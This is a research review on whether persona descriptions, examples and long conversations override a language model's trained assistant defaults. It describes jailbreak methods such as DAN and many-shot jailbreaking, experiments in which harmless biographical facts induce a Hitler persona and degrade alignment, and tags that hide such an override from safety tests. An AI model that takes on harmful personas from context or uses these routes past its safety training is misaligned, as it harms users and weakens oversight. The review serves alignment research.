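# Does a richer persona description override a language model's trained defaults?

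## Trained defaults, personas and the ways context can grow

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models whose further training has given them a default character. They answer politely, refuse to help build a bomb, and tell anyone who asks that they are an AI. A user or developer can ask for a different character in one sentence or many pages. Most people would guess that a long enough description of a ship's captain would make the model act like the captain instead of the assistant. Several research groups have varied the amount of such text and measured the effect. Their results are hard to compare without knowing where the default character comes from and what "more text" can mean.

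### How a model comes to have a default

Language models are trained in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text that includes books, code, news and forum threads. The result is called a base model. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. To continue a quarrel on a forum, the model has to keep track of two people who want different things. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of a short passage completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David has been after the same job for months and gives her a lukewarm reference. Producing that story requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The paper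 uses the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate.

A base model can play almost anyone, which makes it awkward to use. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009, much like a badly scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the second stage of training, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

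A simple way to get an assistant from a base model is to format the prompt as a transcript, with a user's question followed by a label announcing the assistant's reply. The most likely continuation is then an answer. Marks and colleagues recount that Askell and colleagues did this in 2021, putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Context alone therefore produced the assistant character at first, which is relevant to whether context can undo it.

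Post-training, the second stage, makes that character the default by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning continues next-token training on text made up only of questions with good answers. Preference fine-tuning collects judgments about which of several answers is better, trains a second model to score answers based on those judgments, and adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

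The Assistant persona is the helpful AI character that training produces. A model's trained default is how it behaves when nobody assigns it a persona, including its self-description, values, refusals and accuracy. Researchers disagree about how firmly post-training fixes this default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude from measurements inside three models that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

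### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as updating a probability distribution over personas. Pre-training leaves the model with many hypotheses about who the Assistant in a transcript might be, including helpful, rude and manipulative characters. Each post-training example then counts as evidence. If training favours the answer *y* to the request *x*, hypotheses on which the Assistant would say *y* become more probable and the others less so. Post-training narrows the distribution without reducing it to a single persona, and the text the model meets in use shifts it further. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what would count as one mind in a language model, describes post-training as changing the probabilities of personas within a repertoire that survives.

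The best support for this account comes from training that generalises in unexpected ways. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. A model trained to write insecure code also produced text about harming people, but this wider change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The account explains the first result because a speaker who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the past. It explains the second because someone who inserts security holes without being asked is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is following instructions.

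There is also evidence that the other characters stay available. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In one open model, OLMo-3, vectors for four traits were already present within the first 0.22% of pre-training. Post-training changed how these traits showed in behaviour without erasing them.

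The account predicts that context, including persona text added to a prompt, should matter. It explains many-shot jailbreaks as an effect of context. These prompts show the Assistant agreeing to one harmful request after another, until the evidence that it agrees to everything is overwhelming. But the account doesn't specify how many sample answers would have as much effect as a page of biography.

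A persona prompt may not be evidence about the Assistant at all. The insecure-code result suggests it isn't, because an explicit request explained the behaviour away in that case. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. By the same reasoning, a model told to be a ship's captain might still be the Assistant, playing a captain because someone asked. This reasoning extrapolates from training to prompting, and it might not hold.

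The authors also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, in which the underlying model has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the model resembles an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a fairly simple mechanism that picks which persona to show.

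When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a numbered recipe for anthrax with no chat format, and hence no Assistant speaking, it changed the subject every time. In another test, the model had to continue a message from the human side of a conversation. The message promised a dice problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails, then broke off just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas the base model typically split about evenly over many variants of the test. Marks and colleagues take such results as evidence against the most extreme view, on which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text. They allow that some trained prohibitions could act like a filter on everything the simulation outputs. If that is right, a model could speak as the captain throughout and still refuse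 exactly what it refuses without the persona.

### One captain, three kinds of dose

A persona prompt is text that describes the character a model should play. It usually goes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. A short one might be "You are the captain of a merchant ship in 1850." A longer one might spend a page on the captain's home port, debts, temper, contempt for steamships and the mate he lost off Cape Horn.

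A developer can also replace the description with examples of the captain talking. When asked what makes a good morning, he says a following wind and a dry deck, and when asked about money, he grumbles about the owners. Each question with its answer is one shot, so twenty of them make a twenty-shot prompt. In all these cases the change in behaviour is in-context learning, because material in the prompt causes it and the weights stay the same. The change disappears when the prompt is removed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with in-weights learning, which happens during training.

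Persona context can also grow through conversation. After a hundred rounds, each consisting of a user message and a reply, the context is long, but the model has written much of it. The model predicts each new reply from text that includes its earlier replies, whether or not they stayed in character. The topic also affects how much the conversation adds about the persona. A hundred rounds about life at sea supply much more material about the captain than a hundred rounds about shortbread and travel plans.

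The amount of persona context can therefore be measured in shots, words of description, or rounds of conversation, but these units don't convert into one another. A page of description may have the same number of words as twenty short sample answers, but it states what the captain is like, while the model has to infer this from the answers.

### What the hypothesis claims

The idea that a richer persona overrides the trained default combines three claims, and an experiment can support one while refuting another.

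- *Dose dependence*: more persona context produces more change from the trained default.
- *Systematic effect*: the relation holds across models and personas, and does not depend on one lucky pairing.
- *Override*: where the persona and the default would act differently, the model comes to act as the persona would.

A persona's effect can depend on dose, meaning how rich the description is, without overriding the trained default. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 99 times in 100 with no persona, 95 times with a short description and 90 with a long one. The longer description has more effect, but the model still usually refuses. Override can also occur without dose dependence. In December 2022, ChatGPT users found that a short prompt telling it to pretend to be DAN, for "do anything now", got it to produce content it normally refused. Understanding AI counts at least 13 versions of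 the prompt over the following year as OpenAI patched one after another, and judges that developers have since mostly won against casual users of such tricks. If one line already produces the full effect, a study comparing it with a page-long description will find no effect of dose.

The systematic claim needs its own test because persona effects can be regular within one model but be of little help in predicting those in another. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 57 persona attributes, such as gender or appetite for risk, shifted answers in seven pairs of small open models, each pair being one model before and after further training. In some pairs, the shifts on old questions predicted the shifts on new ones, but patterns from another pair added little. When the prompt was reworded, relearning the pattern gave better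 predictions than rescaling the old one in all six pairs tested.

To test whether a persona overrides a model's trained defaults, the persona must also conflict with them. A model playing a courteous, law-abiding captain gives the same advice it would give as the Assistant, but in a captain's language, so a convincing performance shows little about whether the persona or the defaults determine its behavior.

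### Four outcomes, and why they can part company

"Acting as the persona" covers at least four things that researchers measure.

| Outcome | What it measures | A test with the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the model speaks as the persona and keeps doing so when challenged | "Are you a computer program?" |
| Values | What the model advises, endorses or agrees to do | Should a sailor who overslept lose a day's pay? |
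| Refusals | Which requests the model turns down | A request for help in poisoning a rival crew |
| Accuracy | Whether facts and reasoning stay correct | What causes scurvy? |

Identity adoption is the degree of change in the first row, and value drift is the degree of change in the second. In the accuracy row, a wrong answer may be faithful acting. A captain in 1850 cannot know about vitamin C, for example, so a researcher has to decide beforehand whether to count a wrong answer about scurvy as an error.

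Three doses and four outcomes give twelve combinations, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the rest. For example, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested two ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B fifteen historical personas. The model adopted the identity in 100% of cases with a system prompt, but in only 50.4% with 32 facts about the person placed in the context. Someone who saw only the second result would think the model rather resistant to adopting a persona.

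A possible reason is that descriptions and examples rely on different parts of the model. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave small Llama models simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, through either written instructions or worked examples. They then identified the 20 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, that contributed most in each case. Instructions and examples shared only seven of the 20 in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones, whereas short and long instructions relied on nearly the same heads. None of the tasks involved a persona, so applying the result to personas is a guess, but it gives a reason to doubt that a finding about examples will carry over to descriptions.

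A persona can also affect different outcomes differently. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, report that a model can fully adopt a persona's voice while its behaviour stays the same. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that telling a model it is an expert improved its alignment but reduced its accuracy.

### Rival predictions

There are at least three views of how behaviour should change as the dose grows.

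Bigelow and colleagues argue that examples add up as evidence about who is speaking, so as more are added, the model's behavior should change slowly at first, then suddenly, and then level off. They fit a formula for the model's belief in a persona to this curve.

If the persona prompt works as an instruction, the model's behavior should depend on the prompt's content, not its length. A model given a dozen-word description of a captain should then behave like one given a two-thousand-word description of the same captain.

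If a long conversation dilutes the persona, the model should gradually return to its default behavior. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) report this return in *Persistent Personas?*, based on dialogues of more than 100 rounds.

The three predictions could all be right, because the first is about shots, the second about words and the third about rounds. But some findings about words and rounds already fit poorly with the second and third. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) gives the instruction view some support. When personas grew from 12 tokens to more than 2,000 with the same core attributes, the distances between them inside the models stayed roughly stable. Yet *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* attributes most of the performance gain from persona prompts in reasoning-distilled models (models trained on the worked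 reasoning of stronger ones) to the added length. An expert persona did worse than a random one in those models, so the content of the role did not help.

Dilution raises a different problem because the default can change too. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed the ordinary Assistant persona through long coding sessions in 23 models. Some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they described themselves, and the drift did not build up steadily. A persona that fades over a hundred rounds may therefore be fading towards a default that has itself shifted, so it should be compared with a model given no persona, at the same point in the same kind of conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues included such a comparison.

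## Persona examples counted one by one

The amount of persona information is easiest to measure when it comes as examples, or shots, because a researcher can add them one at a time. Bigelow and colleagues did this in the study behind the first of the three predictions, that behaviour changes slowly, then suddenly, then levels off. Their formula for the curve has four adjustable parameters and separates two reasons a trained default can be hard to override: the model may start far from the persona, or it may learn little from each example.

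### Five personas in yes-or-no questions

The experiment used five sets of 1,000 statements, each written around one kind of person. Three sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists group as the "dark triad". The other two covered moral nihilists and people who believe life has no meaning. For each statement, the model had to answer yes or no to the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" One example in the paper is about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. The persona's answer was yes for half the statements and no for the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona by always saying yes.

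Each prompt was a conversation with up to 128 statements, each answered as the persona would answer it, followed by a new statement. For each of 25 prompt lengths, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability the model gave the persona's answer. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The researchers checked the results on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size but come from other developers. In all three, more examples made the persona's answer more likely, until the models gave it almost every time.

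Examples did override the default for these five personas. But the researchers had picked personas that the models would reject at first but were expected to match almost perfectly within 128 shots. The result therefore shows what the change looks like when it happens, but gives little evidence of how many personas would produce it.

### From prior odds to a formula

The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats each example in a prompt as evidence about what kind of source is producing the text. Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to post-training. The model's next answer is a weighted average of what each possible source would produce, with more weight on sources that fit the prompt better. Bigelow and colleagues reduce the possibilities to two, the persona and everything else. They call the weight on the persona the model's "belief" in it, a technical term that doesn't imply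 conviction.

The derivation is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the persona is speaking, given some evidence, equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the persona is speaking divided by its probability otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log odds of the persona are a starting value plus whatever the examples contribute.

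The starting value is *b*, the log odds with no examples in the prompt. It is negative for a persona that is unlikely under the trained default, and more negative the less likely the persona is.

Every sample answer, or shot, in the experiment fits the persona and contradicts the alternative. If each shot counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of shots, *N*. But earlier studies of long prompts had found diminishing returns, so the formula gives later shots less weight. The *n*th shot adds an amount proportional to 1/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The total over *N* shots is approximately γN^(1−α), where γ measures how strongly the examples count. With α = 0 there is no discount. With α = 0.5 the evidence grows as the square root of the number of shots, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. The discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule alone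 and was added to match how models behave.

The last term comes from activation steering, which changes behaviour by adding a direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. To find the direction, the researchers recorded the activations for questions ending in the persona's answer and for the same kind of question ending in the opposite answer, then subtracted one average from the other. They added this direction at a single layer, multiplied by a strength *m* that could be positive or negative. If the activations represent the persona along a straight line, each unit of *m* adds the same amount, *a*, to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. The whole formula is then:

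log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Steering and the starting value appear side by side in the formula because neither depends on the number of examples, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a shift of the prior. Activation capping, by contrast, only keeps activations within a set range. In the experiment, positive steering reduced the number of examples needed and negative steering increased it, as the formula predicts. But at large steering strengths the answers moved towards 50/50, even after many examples, and in another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

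The comparison with a prior also depends on keeping the steering on. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models predict the tosses of a biased coin and altered the activations only once, at the end of a record of earlier tosses. In two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the alteration, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A 27-billion-parameter model with a different architecture retained the alteration about as well as it retained real evidence.

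The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log odds pass zero. Solving for the number of shots at that point gives the crossover:

N∗ = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, the persona's answer leads without any examples.

### How well the formula fits

For each combination of model and persona, the researchers fitted the four numbers *a*, *b*, γ and α to 725 averages, one for each pairing of 25 prompt lengths with 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left out a group of neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

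These results are strong, but the test was easier than it might appear. The held-out data used different steering strengths from the fitted data, but the same prompt lengths and the same persona. The test therefore did not check whether the formula could predict the effect of 100 shots from the effect of ten, or the curve for a new persona from the curves for old ones. Many of the values also lie on the long plateau near 1, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit. The crossover points are a better check because they fall where behaviour is changing. Predicted and measured crossovers correlated at 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

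The fit also supports a limited version of the systematic claim. One equation describes all five personas in all three models, but each pairing of persona and model needs its own four fitted values. Narcissism, for instance, had a later crossover than the other personas in Llama and responded less to steering. The authors suggest that the narcissism statements may give the model a weaker signal of who is speaking.

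### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any model. With no steering (m = 0), b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are −4 plus the square root of the number of shots. The corresponding probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

With no examples, the log odds of the persona's answer are −4, a probability of about 0.02. Four examples raise the log odds to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Sixteen examples raise the log odds to zero and the probability to 0.50, the crossover point. The probability is 0.88 at 36 examples and 0.98 at 64.

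The second and third columns of probabilities below each change one number. The second gives the model a stronger prior against the persona, and the third halves the weight of each example.

| Shots | b = −4, γ = 1 | b = −6, γ = 1 | b = −4, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
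| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 144 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.88 |

The stronger prior moves the crossover from 16 shots to 36. The probability still rises to the same level as before, so writing more examples eventually produces the same persona. The smaller γ also delays the crossover, to 64 shots, but it mainly flattens the curve. Raising the probability from 0.12 to 0.88 takes 48 additional shots with the stronger prior and 128 with the smaller γ.

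With 16 examples, these two altered models would look equally resistant, each giving the persona's answer 12% of the time. With 64, one would give it 88% of the time and the other 50%. Testing with only one number of examples therefore can't show which kind of resistance a model has, and testing with none would make the model that reaches 88% look more resistant.

In this formula, no prior is strong enough to remove the crossover. It would disappear if γ were zero, because the examples would then provide no evidence about the persona. It could also disappear if α were greater than 1, because the total evidence would then stay below a fixed limit, however many examples were given.

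### Why a gradual change can look sudden

The log odds rise without a jump, and each shot adds slightly less than the one before it. The apparent jump comes mostly from converting log odds to probabilities, because probabilities change little when the log odds are far from zero and quickly when they are near it. In the first column of the table, raising the log odds from −4 to −2 adds 0.10 to the probability, and raising them from −2 to 0 adds 0.38.

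The scale of the graph also makes the rise look steeper. Bigelow and colleagues plot behaviour against N^(1−α), and other studies use the logarithm of the number of shots, both of which squeeze the long prompts together. On a linear scale, the probability in the first column rises by about 0.03 per shot almost from the beginning. With the stronger prior, it does start slowly, rising by less than 0.01 per shot over the first sixteen shots and by about 0.02 per shot over the next twenty. If the formula is right, it is also harder to notice early on that examples are moving a model that starts further from the persona.

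A further jump appears when software always picks the more likely answer. In the first column, the probability of the persona's answer rises from 0.47 after 15 shots to 0.53 after 17, so the output would switch completely from the default answer to the persona's. If the model sampled its answers instead, it would give the persona's answer only slightly more often.

These results are averages over 100 sequences of examples, and the paper notes that its formula fits averages better than individual results. A smooth average doesn't prove that each prompt produces a smooth change. If every sequence flipped the model abruptly, but after a different number of examples, the average would still be a gentle S-curve.

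### What post-training changes

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that large numbers of examples can weaken the effect of a model's safety training. The formula raises the more precise question of whether this training lowers only *b* or also γ.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Its formula also has one part for the prior and another for how much the model learns from each example, but it doesn't discount later examples. The paper tested harmful requests and three sets of yes-or-no personality questions from the collection Bigelow and colleagues used. Instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of the unwanted behaviours, but with enough examples, belief in them still rose to its ceiling in both models. Tuning had mostly moved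 the model from the first column of the worked example to the second.

Arora and colleagues' experiments on very small models complicate this a little. They trained the models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, then trained them further to favour one source. Small amounts of ordinary fine-tuning mainly changed the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also changed what the models had learned about the sources, including the favoured one. It altered the shape of the curve enough that every formula fitted less well. So post-training can do more than shift the prior, at least in models this small, but here it also damaged the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

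These results don't prove that language models carry out Bayesian inference. On real models, Arora and colleagues found that formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well as theirs. On artificial data, their formula did better when they fitted each formula to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this kind of extrapolation. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which reviews Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, also warns that good average predictions don't establish Bayesian behaviour. It cites a study in which language models violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must meet when the order of the examples carries no information. The belief formula is safer to use as a compact description of the curve than as a theory of what happens inside the model.

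### How far the result reaches

Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-70B, and the formula predicted its behaviour equally well (r = 0.98). The larger model needed fewer examples, only a few, to match the personas. Greater size did not make this default harder to override, though one comparison within one model family is weak evidence for a trend. All four models date from 2024, and the post-training of current assistants may produce quite different values of *b* and γ.

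Yes-or-no answers make the measurement clean, but they leave out most of what acting as someone involves, such as holding a conversation, giving advice or deciding whether to help with a request. Open answers may also need more examples. The 32 biographical facts in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* produced the identity only about half the time.

It is also unclear what the model learns from the examples. The five personas disagree with the default on most statements, so "answer as this person would" and "give the opposite of your usual answer" lead to nearly the same replies. One of the study's own checks makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. In it, the model labeled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the labels swapped around. This task has three possible answers and no persona, yet the same formula still predicted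 the results well (r = 0.96), although the model needed many more examples. Learning almost any new answering rule would therefore be expected to produce an S-shaped curve, so the curve can't by itself show that the model has taken on a character.

Every example in the persona experiments also fit the persona. A real prompt might mix answers from the ship's captain with answers in the Assistant's ordinary voice. In the derivation, answers that contradict the persona count against it. For the first column of the table, if 48 of the 64 shots fit the persona and 16 contradict it, the net evidence is half what 64 consistent shots would supply, and the probability of the persona's answer falls from 0.98 to 0.50. The persona experiments did not test this prediction.

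The nearest test, reported in *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026), did not use personas. The researchers gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B word sequences produced by random walks on two hidden maps, a grid and a ring, and measured whether it predicted a permitted next word. They fitted a version of the same belief formula. As the ring supplied more of the text, the crossover for the grid came later, partly because there was less grid text to learn from. They also found signs of both maps in the model's activations at once, and concluded that the model both infers the overall structure and copies recent patterns. If that carries over to personas, some of the effect of giving many examples may come from copying, which a written description would not produce.

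The formula has no term for the length of a description. One could treat a description as a fixed addition to the prior, like steering, or as equivalent to a certain number of examples, but the experiment doesn't show how to convert words into either. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples rely on largely different attention heads, which is one reason to doubt that a single conversion rate exists.

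In coin experiments, Li and colleagues gave six models the results of 64 tosses, either written out one by one or summarised as a count of heads and tails. They picked cases where the two versions led a model to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen new tosses to both. In four models, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the full record. In a fifth, the estimate based on the full record moved 2.5 times as far as the other, and in the sixth the two moved about equally. By analogy, a one-page description of the captain and a set of twenty of his answers might produce the same behaviour at first, but hold up differently once the conversation starts to contradict them.

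Prose can certainly change the kind of answer that these experiments measure. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted ten models to hold a belief about themselves, such as being incapable. Each prompt used a single sentence, a persona description, or the description plus 8 to 32 sample reactions. The models then chose among six replies to everyday situations. The most effective of five prompts for each model raised the share of replies that fitted the belief by 6.7 to 21.4 percentage points. Because these figures cover only each model's best prompt, they don't separate the effect of the description from that of the examples.

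## Biographical facts and false answers as examples

In the yes-or-no experiments, the examples and the test questions were of the same kind, so a model could match the persona by reversing its usual answers. Other experiments removed this shortcut by giving examples on one subject and asking about others. Some of these used harmless facts about a person's life, and others used bad advice or common misconceptions. Both kinds of example changed models' answers on subjects the examples didn't mention, and more examples usually changed them more. Researchers disagree about why. The model may be inferring what sort of character is speaking, or its training to follow the context may outweigh its training to be safe.

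### Facts that add up to Hitler

The biographical experiments began with a result about fine-tuning (here, further training on a small dataset). Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each answer is harmless and fits many other people. One, for example, names Wagner as the speaker's favourite music. After training on them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved like Hitler on other subjects too. The same paper describes the model that learned archaic bird names and then answered as if it were in the nineteenth century.

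Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, put facts of this kind in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 up to 32 facts, followed by a single question. Five questions tested identity by asking for the speaker's name, birthplace, year of birth, and mother's and father's names. Five others tested values, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it really thought about women and men, and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The researchers asked each question 20 times at each number of facts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers from 0 to 100 for alignment.

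With six facts, about half of Llama's identity answers matched Hitler, and with 15, nearly all did. The curve had the S shape that the belief formula predicts. GPT-4.1's match rate levelled off at about 90%. Alignment scores fell over the same part of the curve, although none of the facts were about politics or ethics.

It is less clear how far Llama's alignment score fell, because the paper gives two conflicting figures for the same five questions. Its summary says the score dropped from about 92 to about 53, but its description of the curve says it fell to 20–30 with 32 facts. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It uses 53 again when comparing these questions with a larger set, so 53 is the safer figure to quote. GPT-4.1's score fell only to 70–80.

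The five questions also make it unusually easy to express Hitler's views. Asking what someone would do as ruler of the world is close to asking for a dictator's programme. On 38 questions that also covered daily life, science, ethics, and AI in society, Llama's score fell from about 91 to about 74. Within that set, it fell to about 68 on the questions designed to expose misalignment, while the persona had relatively little effect on many of the others, especially those about AI and society. Llama's identity changed almost completely, but how much its values changed depended heavily on the question.

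Qwen3-Next 80B needed more facts than Llama, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, resisted most. But resistance to one character didn't guarantee resistance to another. GPT-4.1 was harder than Llama to turn into Hitler, yet easier to turn into the Terminator, who is a killer in the film set in 1984 and a protector in the sequel. When Berczi and colleagues gave the year as 1984 in the prompt, a single Terminator example led GPT-4.1 to answer as the killer 44% of the time, and more examples raised this to 70–79%. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples.

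In a larger study of nine personas on thirteen models, Kim, Berczi and Ududec also found an S-shaped rise in identity adoption, which passed 50% within three to ten facts. This supports the view that the effect is systematic and grows with the number of facts, at least for identity and for characters like these.

### The same kind of facts about better people

Facts about Hitler do more damage than facts about Marie Curie, so biographical facts don't simply weaken safety training. Kim and colleagues found that models fully adopted harmless personas while giving almost no misaligned answers, but voiced the characteristic views of harmful personas on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%.

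*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split for 44 personas in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. The personas were 24 harmful figures, historical and fictional, and 20 benign ones such as Gandhi, Einstein and Mozart. With 32 facts in the prompt, the model adopted the harmful identities 93% of the time and the benign ones 97% of the time. The average alignment score was 11 for the harmful figures and 90 for the benign ones.

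The scores for individual personas are rough because each persona gave only six identity answers and six alignment answers. Hitler's identity rate in this experiment was only 50% (three of six answers), even though his alignment score was 0. But the difference between the two groups is far too large to be such noise. It also depends on the characters rather than the facts, since the researchers kept every fact harmless in both groups.

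These results distinguish identity adoption from value drift. A model speaking as Darwin no longer describes itself as it was trained to, but its advice may be as safe as before. Value drift depends on both the character and the number of facts in the prompt.

### Characters the model already knows

Berczi and colleagues also tried three datasets that had worked well in fine-tuning. One used the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, one named only Israeli dishes, and one contained the archaic bird names. Fine-tuning on the city names had made GPT-4.1 behave as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s, and fine-tuning on the dishes had made its political answers favour Israel. Putting up to 90 examples from any of the three datasets in a prompt had essentially no effect on the persona.

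The paper concludes that examples can induce a persona only if they point to a coherent character who appears widely in the pre-training data. It describes the model as choosing between broad explanations, such as "the speaker is Hitler", and narrow ones, such as "give this answer to this question". The broad explanation accounts for the speaker's birthplace, musical taste and daily habits together, while the narrow ones need a separate rule for each. If the model has learned enough about the character, the broad explanation can therefore be the simpler way to account for varied facts.

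The three failures don't prove this, because those datasets also had much less variety. Every prompt in the bird dataset asks for the name of a bird species, so the narrow rule "use old names for birds" explains all the examples. A model that knows the nineteenth century well might still have no reason to apply that knowledge to other subjects. Fine-tuning on the same examples does change a model's answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning penalises the narrow rule for being more complicated. That penalty may not apply to a prompt.

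*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used the same kind of facts and provides better evidence for the role of familiarity. Average identity adoption across its fifteen historical personas was 0.3% with four facts, 10% with six, 25% with ten and 50% with 32. Adoption reached 80–100% for the more famous figures and stayed at 0% for the more obscure ones. All the personas got biographical facts, so a lack of variety doesn't explain this gap well. Five of the fifteen were invented types, such as a 1930s radio engineer, with no biography for the model to recognise. If all five stayed at zero, the ten real people averaged about 75% with 32 facts.

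In Berczi and colleagues' experiments, however, even 32 examples pointing to the famous presidents Lincoln, Washington and Franklin Roosevelt produced president-related answers only 40–60% of the time.

Llama could play the obscure characters, since it adopted all of them when a system prompt stated who they were, but it had trouble identifying them from biographical facts. A question about the speaker's name is especially hard because the facts never state it, so the model has to recognise the person to answer correctly.

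This matters for a character a developer has made up, like the ship's captain. The model's training data contains no biography of him, so twenty facts about him may change the model's manner without giving it much of an identity. A written description can state his name, ship and history. The familiarity limit applies to characters the model has to recognise, and gives little reason to expect the same limit for characters the prompt describes outright.

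### Tags that switch a character on

Real prompts may contain both material that supports a persona and material that contradicts it. Berczi and colleagues tested an equal mix of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, such as that an AI has no birthplace. They wrapped each Hitler fact in start and end tags and left the assistant answers untagged. The model answered as Hitler almost every time when the final question had the same tags, but its answers stayed closer to the Assistant's when the question had none. Tagging the assistant answers instead reversed the result.

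The model used the tags to select the examples relevant to the question. If it had simply added up all the evidence, equal numbers of supporting and contrary examples would have roughly cancelled out. When nothing like a tag separated them, contrary examples did slow the change, as simple addition predicts.

Tags could also cause a safety test to miss an override. A tester who asked only untagged questions would see the model behave much like the Assistant, even though the same prompt contained everything needed for the Hitler persona.

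### Using context to reverse training

If context can override a trained default, it should also be able to restore the Assistant after training has replaced it. Berczi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts for five epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch, they added contrary examples to the prompt. In one example, the reply to a question about glasses was that an AI has no physical form and doesn't wear them.

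After two epochs, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time without the contrary examples. Adding them recovered 68% of the alignment that fine-tuning had removed. After five epochs, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the examples recovered only 14% of the lost alignment.

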